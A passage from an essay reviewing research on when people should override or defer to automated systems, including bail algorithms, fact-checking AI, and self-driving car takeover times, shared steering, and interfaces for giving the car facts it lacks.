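The radiology study concluded that, unless people can correct these errors, cases are best assigned either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with the AI's help. Executive control can work this way if the passenger either leaves the driving to the car or takes it over completely. The finding is a stronger objection to having a driver keep one foot near the brake and continually combine their own impressions with the car's behaviour.

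### Judges who overrule risk scores

Bail decisions are a harder test because judges are experienced and the stakes are high. In parts of the United States, an algorithm estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and a judge may follow its recommendation or override it. The judge sees the defendant and the case file, and so may well have relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

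In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. The data come from one US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

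*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which researchers added details from case reports, such as a defendant's address and any aggravating circumstances, to a model that predicted the judges' decisions. The details improved its predictions for the stronger judges and worsened them for the weaker ones. The stronger judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the weaker ones more often jailed people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The sample is small, but it suggests that knowing which extra information matters is more important than having it.

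An override can also introduce prejudice. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. Judges in Virginia, by contrast, often declined to follow a risk tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences. They may have done so because they held different values about punishing the young, rather than because they knew something the tool left out. If so, their overrides resemble a nervous passenger's request to slow down more than a commuter's warning about a closed lane.

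Judges and drivers both have difficulty learning from their overrides. If a judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Angelova and colleagues had to develop statistical methods to get around this. A driver who brakes before the car has reacted never sees what the car would have done. The driver may remember a narrow escape when the car was about to brake by itself, and will then be more confident about the next override. A company could replay the moment in simulation and send the driver the result, providing some of the feedback people need to improve.

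### Deferring by default

The philosopher Benjamin Lange generalizes the broken-leg case in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). The paper starts from the view that a reliable authority's conclusion should replace a person's own reasons. The argument is that if a system is right more often than its user, mixing in the user's opinion will tend to make the answer worse.

Lange objects that an authority may not have considered every reason available to someone less expert. He thinks this danger is greater with AI than with human experts, because a system's good statistical record can lead users to assume that it has taken their reasons into account. A passenger who thinks "it must know about the road works" is making this mistake.

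His alternative is to defer to a reliable system by default, but to withhold or reconsider that deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition covers the commuter's memory of the road crew, but it is too easy to satisfy, because a passenger can nearly always think of some fact the car plausibly lacks, such as the truck driver's tired face. On its own, the condition would allow many of the false exceptions that misled the clinicians. The intervention rule makes it stricter by adding tests of how likely the fact is, how much harm it could lead to, and whether stepping in would still help.

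The track-record argument relies on an average over all cases. A car could be better than a commuter on 999 trips out of 1,000 and still be wrong about the closed lane on the other one. The relevant record covers only the occasions when the person wanted to override, and most of the judges had a bad record even on those. Lange also allows the person to give the system their reason and ask for a new assessment, which avoids choosing between the car's speed measurements and the commuter's knowledge of the closure.

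### Decisions that have to be made in seconds

None of these experiments put people in a moving car, and the participants had much more time than a driver does. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. The commuter behind the truck has ten seconds to remember the road crew, work out whether the car has allowed for it, and act.

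Time pressure seems to make people rely on the machine more. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when the algorithms perform better on average and when people have to decide quickly. In a car, this would lead people to miss cases where they have context the system lacks. But sudden danger may also startle a passenger into grabbing the wheel needlessly, so it is unclear which mistake would be more common.

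The tendency to average opinions is also more dangerous in driving than in forecasting, because a driver needs to commit to one plan. A forecast halfway between 100 and 140 is at worst mediocre. But if the car plans to pass a fallen branch on the left and the passenger wants to pass it on the right, the average of the two paths hits the branch. Similarly, a driver who brakes only partly for a suspected closure may end up beside the truck instead of in front of it or behind it.

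The benefit of showing which facts an algorithm uses probably does carry over to driving. Forecasters in the second experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong improved when they could see this, and a car could display the closures on its map before the trip. The commuter would then have time to check for the road works. If the closure is missing, she can decide in advance to drive that stretch herself. She will then take over early, with a high *s*, and won't have to work out a probability as the truck gets closer.

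### Letting the machine choose when to ask

Since people are poor at choosing when to step in, engineers have tried having the machine choose. In an approach called learning to defer, developers train a system to make predictions and, at the same time, to decide which cases to pass to a person. The training data include people's decisions as well as the correct answers. Training penalises the system for its errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it passes on. Developers can also penalise it for taking up the person's time.

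The system therefore learns to compare its own error rate with a person's for each kind of case. If it expects to be wrong 10 per cent of the time and a person 4 per cent, it should pass the case on as long as the burden of asking is smaller than the benefit of cutting errors by 6 percentage points. Uncertainty alone does not justify asking. In thick fog the car may be wrong 30 per cent of the time, but if the passenger would be wrong just as often, asking gains nothing and the car should slow down or stop.

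In the fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, then a leading model, which had no web access. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 73.3 per cent they would have achieved by copying the AI.

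The totals were similar, but the results differed greatly between easy and hard cases. When the AI's estimate was 50 per cent, it could do no better than chance, while people got 62 per cent right. When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did because they gave too much weight to their own information. Of the statements participants marked as definitely false, 29 per cent were true. They also made less effort when the AI was certain, spending about 40 per cent less time than when its estimate was 50 per cent.

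Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement was for the AI to decide alone when its probability estimate was below about 33 per cent or above about 69 per cent, and for people to decide the rest. They predicted that this would be 75.1 per cent accurate. They tested five arrangements in a second experiment, and all the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Showing people the AI's estimate in the cases it passed on raised accuracy by only about 0.3 points, since an uncertain estimate gives them little information.

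The benefit nearly disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement still passed some cases to people, though far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than having the AI decide everything. They estimated this from the earlier participants' results, not a new experiment. Their calculation also allows for the AI to search the web, which had been a human advantage.

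Learning to defer has a more basic weakness when the machine's inputs give no sign that a fact is missing. The system uses the same inputs to decide whether to defer to the driver as it uses to predict. Two stretches of motorway may produce identical inputs even though only one has a road crew around the bend. Any rule based only on those inputs will defer on both stretches or on neither.

More accurate confidence estimates don't solve this. If the truck pulls out in 20 of every 1,000 scenes that look like this one, an estimate of 2 per cent is perfectly calibrated. But the estimate is the same in all 1,000 scenes, so it can't identify the 20 in which the car should ask the driver. Software that detects unusual inputs won't help either, because a truck holding a steady speed in an open lane is common on a motorway.

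The car can still learn where people tend to know more than it does. If passengers have often taken over near one junction, or if daily commuters have proved better informed than tourists, a deferral rule can use the location and the passenger's travel history as inputs. Suppose the distraction of a question counts as a loss of 0.1, and learning of the closure as a gain of 26, as in the truck example. Asking is then worthwhile if more than about one passenger in 260 has such a fact and reports it correctly. The chance may well be that high near a junction where crews work every week. On most stretches it will be far lower, and passengers who hear the same question before every overtaking manoeuvre will soon answer without thinking. If nobody has ever reported road works on a stretch, the car has no basis for asking about them, so the commuter has to volunteer the information.

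## Taking the wheel: handover when asked and handover by choice

The commuter behind the truck can act on what she knows by taking the wheel, provided that control passes to her in time. This was the last premise of the argument for executive control, and researchers have tested it more than any other. Almost all their experiments study takeover requests, in which the system asks for help from a driver who may know nothing about the scene. A driver who initiates a takeover already knows the decisive fact and can choose when to take control.

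### From the warning to a steady car

Suppose a car driving itself at 100 km/h issues a takeover request while its driver is reading. She has to notice the chime or voice, put down her magazine and look up. She then has to find the other vehicles, including those behind her, and work out the reason for the request, such as a stationary van blocking the lane. She decides whether to brake or change lanes, puts her hands and feet on the controls and acts. Finally, she has to stabilise the car, because a hurried first movement usually needs correcting.

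*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same sequence. The steps can overlap, so the driver's hands may reach the wheel while she is still working out what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time people take to put their hands back on the wheel hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. Most of the variation in take-over time probably comes from understanding the situation and deciding what to do. A car that hands over control as soon as it detects hands on the wheel may therefore do so too early.

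Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually defined as more than 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent of the brake pedal's travel. This measure ignores what the driver does after that input, so a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after two seconds gets a better time than one who checks the mirror and brakes after four.

Drivers can steer badly for a while after a handover even when the decision was right. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues had 22 people drive a short test-track course with a lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start each time. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, making the steering far more sensitive to imitate the feel of a higher speed. The drivers knew about the change and could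 try it on the straight. They still wobbled the wheel as they corrected themselves, according to the Stanford account by Kubota (2016), though nobody missed the turn. When the normal steering returned, they had to adjust again and at first turned the wheel too little.

That change was much larger than most drivers would ever experience. But a driver who last steered at 50 km/h in town may take over at 110 km/h on a motorway. Mole, Markkula and colleagues found in *Drivers Fail to Calibrate to Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* that people did not adjust to changes in speed while the car was driving itself.

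### The average driver and the slowest

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The mean of these averages is 2.72 seconds, but they range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took less than a second, while people who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. Takeover time therefore measures how long people think they have as well as how long they need.

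In the meta-analysis, drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already done a takeover earlier in the experiment, and when they could hear or feel the request instead of only seeing it. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age made no consistent difference. Almost all the studies used simulators, where drivers are in no physical danger if they react slowly.

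In his thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson (2017) objected that researchers had mostly studied emergencies. Drivers in the 25 studies he reviewed got an average of 6.4 seconds' notice, whereas most handovers on real roads should be routine. He had 26 people drive a simulated motorway at 70 mph. At intervals, a voice said "please resume control", and they could take as long as they liked. The median response time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those reading a magazine. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds. Eriksson also published the takeover results with Neville Stanton.

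Applied to the truck on the motorway, these medians look good enough. From 110 metres back, gaining about 11 metres every second, the commuter has to get down to the truck's speed before she reaches it. The longer she takes to start braking, the harder she has to brake:

| Seconds before she brakes | Gap left (metres) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 0.6 |
| 4.6 | 59 | 1.0 |
| 6.1 | 42 | 1.5 |
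| 8 | 21 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.2 |

If she takes over within about six seconds, she can brake gently. At eight seconds she has to brake hard, with traffic behind her, and at nine she is close to the limit of what a car can do on a dry road. These figures leave no safety margin and apply only if the truck stays in its lane until she has slowed down. A three-second delay that barely affects a quick driver can make a slow driver crash.

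Averages hide those slow drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Eriksson's times may also make drivers look faster than they are, because his participants got a new instruction every 30 to 45 seconds and never had long to become absorbed in anything. Takeovers in real cars have been faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but the drivers were probably company test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

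A takeover depends on the hazard as well as the driver. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 people in a simulator take over either for a crashed vehicle in the left lane or for a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there. From first touching the controls to clearing the hazard, drivers took about 15 seconds with the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less with the crashed vehicle. They also braked harder for the pedestrian. A conversation or a memory task beforehand had no detectable effect on this time.

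The last result doesn't show that distraction is harmless, because both tasks left people's eyes and hands free, and the measurement started only once the driver had responded, so it would miss a late response. Part of the difference between the hazards may also arise because drivers can go round a wreck without slowing much but may have to stop for a person. The experiment does show that a quick first response can be followed by a long manoeuvre, during which the driver still needs to understand what other people are doing.

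### Taking over by choice

Zhang and colleagues included only takeovers that followed a request or a critical event. The largest body of evidence on handover therefore leaves out cases where a driver takes over although nothing has visibly gone wrong, which matter most for the context gap.

Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, compared the two kinds of handover directly. Sixteen drivers searched for arrows on a laptop while a simulated car drove itself along a quiet three-lane motorway. In some trials a voice asked them to take over, and in others they had to take over unprompted after completing 280 searches. They took over only the steering and had no time limit.

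Drivers took an average of 5.0 seconds to resume steering when the car requested a handover and 9.5 seconds when they started it themselves. The slowest 5 per cent of driver-initiated handovers took more than half a minute. In driver-initiated handovers, drivers also kept their hands on the wheel for over a second longer before pressing the button, and made fewer small steering corrections afterwards. Maggi and colleagues suggest that drivers were using the time to assess the traffic and their own readiness.

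On this reading, the slower takeover is the better one, but the evidence is weak. With 16 people, the difference in time only just reached statistical significance. The driver-initiated trials were also prompted by a number on a laptop instead of a fact about the road, so we can't tell from them how a driver would act after just remembering a closed lane. She might take over faster because she has a reason, or check the mirrors less because she is thinking about the closure.

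Drivers also had to change lanes soon after taking over, sometimes with a car in the blind spot, and those who had chosen to take over did no better at this than those whom the car had asked. Drivers did better with more time, crashing half as often after 15 seconds of gradual handover as after 2 seconds. The simulator's single screen made the other car hard to see, so the crash rate itself means little. But the result fits the commuter's position. Her memory of the road works helps her understand the situation and decide what to do, but the motorcycle behind her is as new to her as to any driver who has just looked up.

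Her advantage is that she can take over early. If she does so two kilometres before the closure, at 100 km/h, she has 72 seconds, more than twice as long as almost all of the drivers in the simulator needed. She can look around, settle into the steering and slow down with no truck nearby. The time needed to resume driving is therefore a minor problem when people know the relevant facts in advance. Remembering to act at the right place is harder, because a passenger absorbed in a film may pass the last sensible point for taking over before she thinks of the road crew.

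### A person who stops driving also stops watching the road

The commuter knows about the closure because she looked at the road this morning. If the car had driven her to work while she read, she might have passed the crew without noticing it and had nothing to add in the evening. Automation weakens the case for keeping a person in charge, partly because it takes away the experience that made the person useful.

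The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators have to watch for rare faults, which people do poorly. When one occurs, they must take over by hand with skills they have seldom practiced. A more reliable system gives its operators less practice, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training.

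Evidence on skill loss is mixed. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1950s experiment in which people learned to keep a model plane on target, then returned after a year or two without practice. They did worse at first but regained their earlier level in about 15 minutes. That is reassuring for a pilot with a long flight ahead, but a driver who takes over to get past a closed lane needs the skill in the first few seconds. The evidence that automation itself erodes drivers' skill is mostly anecdotal, such as reports from Tesla owners who feel uneasy in an ordinary car.

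The best-known case of a backup driver failing to prevent a crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself, with a paid operator behind the wheel, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. When it detected that a collision was imminent, it waited another second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. It alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact.

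The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least soften the impact. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but seldom reviewed the recordings.

This was an inference gap, since the car had Herzberg's position throughout and the operator needed no knowledge of Tempe to see that a woman was crossing the road. A takeover request 0.2 seconds before impact could not have saved her, so her only protection was a driver-initiated takeover by the operator, whose job was to watch the road. If someone paid to watch the road stops watching, a commuter who has made the same trip two hundred times probably will too.

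The commuter can exercise executive control without constantly watching the road, as long as the car can detect pedestrians by itself. But she can't also serve as the backup for a car that sometimes misses them. If a company relies on her for both, her inattention is a defect in the company's design, however carelessly she behaves.

She would keep some of her context even after years of reading in the car. She would still hear from a neighbour that the bridge is shut, and know which house the ambulance always visits. Knowledge that comes from watching the road would fade first. This loss isn't inevitable. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who had a reason to stay attentive were more aware of the traffic with automation, probably because they no longer had to steer. On a routine commute, though, drivers rarely have such a reason.

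### Earlier notice and better explanations

Advance notice of a handover helps most when it gives drivers enough time to act. In one experiment that Eriksson reviewed, drivers who got 2 seconds' notice took an average of 4.3 seconds to resume control, so the typical driver was too late. With 30 seconds' notice, they took between 7 and 9 seconds. Two other studies put the minimum for a safe takeover at about 7 or 8 seconds. When the automation switched itself off without a takeover request, drivers needed 10 to 15 seconds to regain control.

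If a request comes very early, the driver may see an empty road, take the request for a false alarm and go back to her film. Liang and colleagues conclude that giving drivers more notice than they need improves outcomes, but giving them far too much makes outcomes worse again. They propose adjusting the notice each time by predicting how long the driver will need in that situation and adding a buffer. A car might predict 3 seconds for someone watching the road and 6 for someone reading, then add 4 seconds to each. Nobody has yet established how large the buffer should be.

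To give 10 seconds' notice at 100 km/h, a car needs information about a problem 280 metres before reaching it. Cameras and lidar can't provide that round a bend, so long notice depends on maps and reports. Eriksson points out that navigation services already warn drivers about many road works, so there is little excuse for last-minute handover requests at those sites.

Drivers may also respond sooner if they know why they are taking over. Eriksson thinks that the drivers whose automation switched itself off were slow partly because they were given no explanation, and he cites evidence that relevant information speeds up a response. A message such as "Stopped van in your lane" directs the driver's eyes to the hazard, which "Please resume control" does not. The message has to be short, since a 15-word sentence takes about six seconds to say, and many drivers need no longer than that to take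 over. It can also contain only what the system has detected, so an explanation will be least useful when the system has misinterpreted the scene.

Hospital and control-room staff have long used spoken routines to pass work from one shift to the next. Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, tried spoken handover in a simulator with two steering wheels. Forty drivers, paired with strangers, handed a car back and forth on a motorway, with one of each pair playing the part of the automation. At first they could do this however they liked, and in 85 per cent of handovers they said only that they were handing over and that the other driver had control.

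The pairs then tried four set routines. In the first, the outgoing driver went through a checklist of hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action, and the incoming driver repeated each item. In the second, the outgoing driver asked the incoming driver questions based on the same checklist, such as what was in the left lane. In the third, the incoming driver asked any questions they wanted. The fourth was a silent 60-second countdown. Drivers complained that the checklists were slow and that repeating everything was annoying. Many liked asking their own questions because they could find out just what they needed. The countdown was quick, but several drivers found it stressful or unsafe.

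When the pairs could again choose freely, only 30 per cent of handovers were bare exchanges, and the drivers passed on about four times as many kinds of information as before. By then they had also practised dozens of handovers, which may explain part of the change. A real car would handle open questions less well than these human partners, who could understand anything a driver asked about the scene. But the experiment is still a good argument for a car that gives one essential fact first and answers questions if there is time.

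Clark and colleagues also found that cars slowed slightly in the first two seconds after every kind of handover, then sped up again. On a busy motorway, the driver behind may notice the slowdown before the person who has just taken over does.

Monitoring the driver can help the car judge how much notice to give. Cameras in several car models already track the driver's eyes and warn her when she looks away for too long. Researchers have also monitored heart rate, sweating and brain activity, though Azimi and colleagues found that the type of hazard affected how people drove far more than the task they had been doing did. The car therefore needs to monitor the road as well as the driver. It still can't detect what she remembers, and her gaze is an unreliable guide to what she is thinking about, since she may be thinking about dinner while looking at the road or reading on her phone that the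 right lane is closed.

### Giving the driving back

Once the commuter has let the truck in, she will want to return to her film. Researchers have studied the handover from driver to car much less, and Eriksson found no earlier measurements of it. When a voice told the drivers in his study that automation was available, they took a median of 4.2 to 4.4 seconds to switch it on, and some took more than 20. The delay is harmless as long as the person keeps driving until the car has taken over.

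The car still has no information about the lane closure, so the context gap remains. The truck is now in the left lane ahead of the commuter, and the right lane looks empty. A car that follows the rule to keep right may well move into the right lane, which ends round the bend. Unless the commuter can tell the car about the closure, she has to keep the wheel until she has passed the cones. A driver who returns control as soon as the first danger has passed may have to take over again a few seconds later, with less room.

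Confusion over who is driving is a risk in both directions. De Winter and colleagues use the term "mode error" for an action that would be right in one state of a system but is wrong in its current state. For example, a driver takes her hands off the wheel because she believes the car is steering, when only the cruise control is on. Such errors become more likely when a system has many states and switches between them by itself.

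Maggi and colleagues saw something close to this. In one of their handover methods, the car kept steering firmly for up to 15 seconds after the driver requested control, then let go. When the car started the handover, half the drivers wandered more in their lane afterwards with this method than with the others. The researchers think these drivers assumed the car was still in charge. Drivers' answers about how much authority they had varied little between arrangements. They said they had most of it, even while the car was doing most of the steering.

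Pilots hand over control by saying aloud who has it and waiting for the other to confirm. A car can copy this routine by requiring two deliberate steps, such as putting hands on the wheel and pressing a button, and by continuing to drive until it has detected both. This slows the takeover, so a driver who has just seen a child run into the road should be able to brake without completing those steps first.

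### Taking turns or sharing the wheel

All these handovers are forms of traded control, in which either the person or the machine performs the task at any given moment. In shared control, both perform it together. In cars, this usually works through touch. Motors gently turn the steering wheel towards the path the software has chosen, and the driver, whose hands stay on the wheel, can go along with the push or resist it. An accelerator pedal can give similar guidance on speed by pushing back as the car gets close to the one in front.

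In the debate by de Winter and colleagues, David Abbink argues that traded control causes the problems Bainbridge described and that shared control avoids them. He says a driver who feels every steering movement notices when the machine is about to do something odd, stays in practice and never has to turn their attention back to driving from something else. In one simulator study, the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed in their lane, while everyone using full automation ran off the road. Abbink thinks drivers should keep their hands on the wheel as long as the law holds them responsible for the machine's mistakes.

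Joost de Winter replies that sharing control keeps the human errors that automation is supposed to remove. Shared steering improves lane keeping by a few centimetres over ordinary driving, but in one experiment people using it drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which offsets some of the benefit. The driver and the software may also steer against each other, for example when she wants to change lanes and the software is keeping the car in its lane, and many drivers will then switch the system off.

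De Winter's best figures come from a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. He uses the study's crash rates to estimate what would happen if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into danger in the rest. In 1,000 emergencies, there would be 10 collisions if the machine steered alone, 55 if it shared control with a firm push and 228 if it shared control with a gentle one. When control was shared, people resisted or weakened manoeuvres that would have worked. He estimates that the machine alone would still have fewer collisions than shared control even if it were right only 75 per cent of the time.

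De Winter and Abbink are partly arguing about different failures. De Winter is concerned with emergencies that the car has detected, in which the driver's steering mostly gets in the way. In Abbink's example, the car has missed a sensor failure, and only the driver's steering keeps it on the road. Sebastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, proposes traded control for simple roads where the car can give long notice or stop safely by itself, and shared control where the car's limits are unclear and problems develop quickly. This is sensible, but his performance curves for the two methods are hypotheses, and few experiments have compared the methods using the same software.

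Sharing control seems suited to context gaps, because these are failures the machine has not detected, but it works only if the driver keeps her hands on the wheel for the whole trip, which gives up most of the benefit she bought the automation for. Sharing also suits small corrections better than changes of plan. On a test track where the software steered uncomfortably close to a parked car, drivers preferred sharing because they could ease the car away without switching anything off. However, a commuter who wants to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre needs the automation to stop carrying it out.

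The simulator study by Maggi and colleagues supports giving way at once to a driver who chooses to take over. When the car kept steering strongly during the handover, drivers who had started it themselves applied almost 50% more force than when the car had asked them to take over. The researchers recommend a gradual handover with firm guidance after a takeover request, when the driver is still getting oriented, but not after a handover the driver starts. A car could easily follow this rule because it always has a record of whether it or the driver started the handover.

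## Telling the machine what it does not know

A commuter who takes the wheel to let the truck in has to keep driving until she has passed the cones. If she could tell the car about the closed lane, it could let the truck in, stay out of the right lane and keep driving. She would not have to steer at 100 km/h after an hour of not steering, or look for the motorcycle behind her, whose position the car has already measured. But the car's software needs an input for the lane closure, or for the choice that follows from it, such as staying out of the right lane.

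### Intervening without taking over

Schmidt and Herrmann define an intervention as a user diverting an automated process from its preset course while it is running, after which the automation resumes. In their parking example, someone parking an ordinary car checks and corrects its movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds, while a driver with parking assistance only picks a space and starts the manoeuvre. An intervention interface gives the driver a level of control between these two. It shows what the automation is doing without demanding much attention, suggests what the driver could change, and makes changes easy to undo.

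The wheel and pedals are poor tools for this. If a driver presses the accelerator of a self-driving car and then lifts her foot, she may want to slow down or to let the car choose its own speed again. An on/off switch is a problem because drivers can forget to reset it. Truck drivers who turn off automatic distance braking sometimes forget to turn it back on, and Schmidt and Herrmann write that this regularly leads to motorway accidents. An intervention should therefore end by itself. The commuter's message about the closed lane should expire once the car is past the road works, unless she wants the car to keep it for the trip home.

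Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions into six levels. In his main example, a driver watches her car park itself. When a group of preschoolers approaches, she pauses the car until they have passed. Another time, she notices the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. She can park by hand or tell the car to change direction further from the tree this time.

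| Level | What the person does | What passes to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process, as for the preschoolers | The car receives a stop signal, and nobody drives |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control for a while, as in parking by hand | The person receives control |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for now, such as the distance from the tree | The car receives information |
| 4 | Makes such a change to find out what happens | The car receives information |
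| 5 | Makes such a change for a later period | The car receives information |
| 6 | Changes one or more processes while allowing for side effects on others | The car receives information |

Only the second level is a handover. The boundaries are blurry, though, because Herrmann ranks the levels by mental effort rather than by who is in control. He puts the spoken command "slow down" at level 2, although the car would still be doing the driving, and puts driving more slowly through beautiful scenery at level 3. He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested them on users. He knows of individual controls that allow interventions, but of no complete interface to test.

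Herrmann's driver could also stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle. This would work for the same reason that a patrol car in the gap stopped the Waymo on Interstate 280. The software can account for an obstacle but has no input for tree roots. If the tree is outside her house, she will have the same problem every evening. Herrmann recommends permanently changing the system when people keep making the same correction.

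### Where the information enters

*Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Honda's European research institute, distinguishes four levels at which a person can help an automated car: perception, prediction, plan and execution. The commuter could help with the truck at any of them.

| Level | What she contributes | What the car still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The right lane is closed round the bend | That the truck will pull out, and how to respond |
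| Prediction | The truck will pull out | How to respond |
| Plan | Let the truck in | When and how hard to brake |
| Execution | Her foot on the brake | Nothing, for the moment |

Researchers have built systems for most of these levels. At the perception level, Colley and colleagues let people in a simulator name objects that the car could not classify. People named them correctly but had little time to do so at speed, and the method helps only when the car detects that it has failed to classify something. At the plan level, the Conduct-by-Wire concept lets the driver choose manoeuvres, such as a lane change, for the car to carry out. At the execution level, the driver and the car share the steering.

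Giving the car a fact at the perception level takes the least effort from the person but leaves the machine the most to work out. If the car has the closure on its map but can't connect it with the truck, it has an inference gap, and hearing about the closure from the commuter won't help. Telling the car that the truck will pull out makes up for both a missing fact and a failed inference.

A prediction also leaves the response to the car. Suppose it raises *p* to 0.9, and holding speed then carries an expected penalty of 27. With a motorcycle close behind, braking hard might carry a penalty of 12 and easing off early a penalty of 2, so the car would ease off. A commuter who hadn't seen the motorcycle might order hard braking, or brake hard herself, and incur the penalty of 12.

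### Warning the car about a truck

Wang and colleagues built a prototype that accepts predictions. Their example is a slow truck in a right lane that is about to end, a situation almost the same as the commuter's. The automated system, which Honda had already demonstrated on public motorways, uses the positions and past movement of nearby vehicles to predict whether they will change lanes. It doesn't use merge signs or a map. It plans for the possible futures it predicts and picks the behaviour with the lowest calculated risk and reasonable comfort.

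To add a prediction, the driver looks at the truck and taps the steering wheel twice. An eye tracker measures the direction of her gaze, and the software selects the vehicle closest to that direction, or rejects the input if every vehicle is more than 30 degrees away. The software treats her selection as a prediction that the vehicle will move into her path, so selecting one on the right adds the prediction "change left". A sound confirms the choice and the vehicle turns red on a screen. The planner then recalculates with the new prediction, and the car may slow down, change lanes or carry on as before.

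Fifteen people tried this in a motorway simulator. Each had three sessions of about 12 minutes, and the warning system was active only in the second. The traffic included vehicles cutting in on their own or out of a tight queue, three lanes narrowing to two, a vehicle crossing two lanes near a fork, and a driver weaving as if drunk. With the warning system, the car came within two seconds of the vehicle ahead 4.8 times on average, compared with 7.0 without it, and spent a fifth less time that close. It also kept a longer time margin before drawing level with slower vehicles.

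However, the participants did not rate the ride or their trust in the car higher. Only 48.7 per cent of their inputs changed what the car did. Sometimes no change was necessary, because the selected vehicle was fast enough or far enough away. At other times the planner couldn't use the input, because it excluded vehicles more than 100 metres ahead and did not predict lane changes where the road markings forbade them. If the commuter had tapped when the truck was 110 metres away, the car would have registered her warning but not changed how it drove.

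Eleven of the 15 participants said the car's behaviour after an input was sometimes unclear, and nine found it annoying or confusing when nothing noticeable happened. The screen showed the car's own predictions as small red arrows that several people missed, so they couldn't tell when a warning would be useful. Four felt obliged to keep giving warnings, which made the car seem less trustworthy. One said that with constant input "it does not feel automated".

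The improvement in driving is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues chose situations that their system handled badly, so the experiment can't show how often a warning would help on an ordinary trip, or how many false warnings people would give on a quiet road. They also discarded 20 clips, about one in seven, because the simulated steering was unstable. Every clue in the scenarios was visible from the driver's seat, so the participants were mostly making up for inference gaps and for signs the system didn't use. The same two taps could just as easily convey a prediction based on what the commuter saw that morning.

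### Choosing what the car does next

A car can also ask its driver to choose between manoeuvres. In *Towards Cooperative Driving*, Walch, Sieber and colleagues had 32 people watch film trailers while a simulated car drove them along a country road at 80 km/h. When the car was 200 metres from a broken-down vehicle, it warned of an unidentified obstacle and began slowing to 40 km/h. It then offered to turn off before the obstacle or hand over control, and in some trials it also offered to pass the obstacle. The participants answered by touching a screen or speaking.

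Participants accepted a lawful proposal in 238 of 256 trials, or 93 per cent. Twenty-six of the 32 said they preferred this to driving past the obstacle themselves. In another 128 trials, a sign prohibited every manoeuvre the car offered, so participants should have taken over. Ten of them approved an unlawful proposal, in 19 trials, and three of the ten said they had misunderstood the sign. Participants had been told that some proposals might break the rules, but drivers who have had a hundred good proposals in a row may check the next one less carefully.

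Drivers took 10 to 12 seconds on average to answer, and speech took about a second longer than touch. Walch and colleagues put the time available at 18 seconds, about the time a car takes to cover 200 metres at 40 km/h. The warning came four seconds before the question, so a typical answer probably left about three seconds to spare. The method also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, so it would not have produced a question about the truck.

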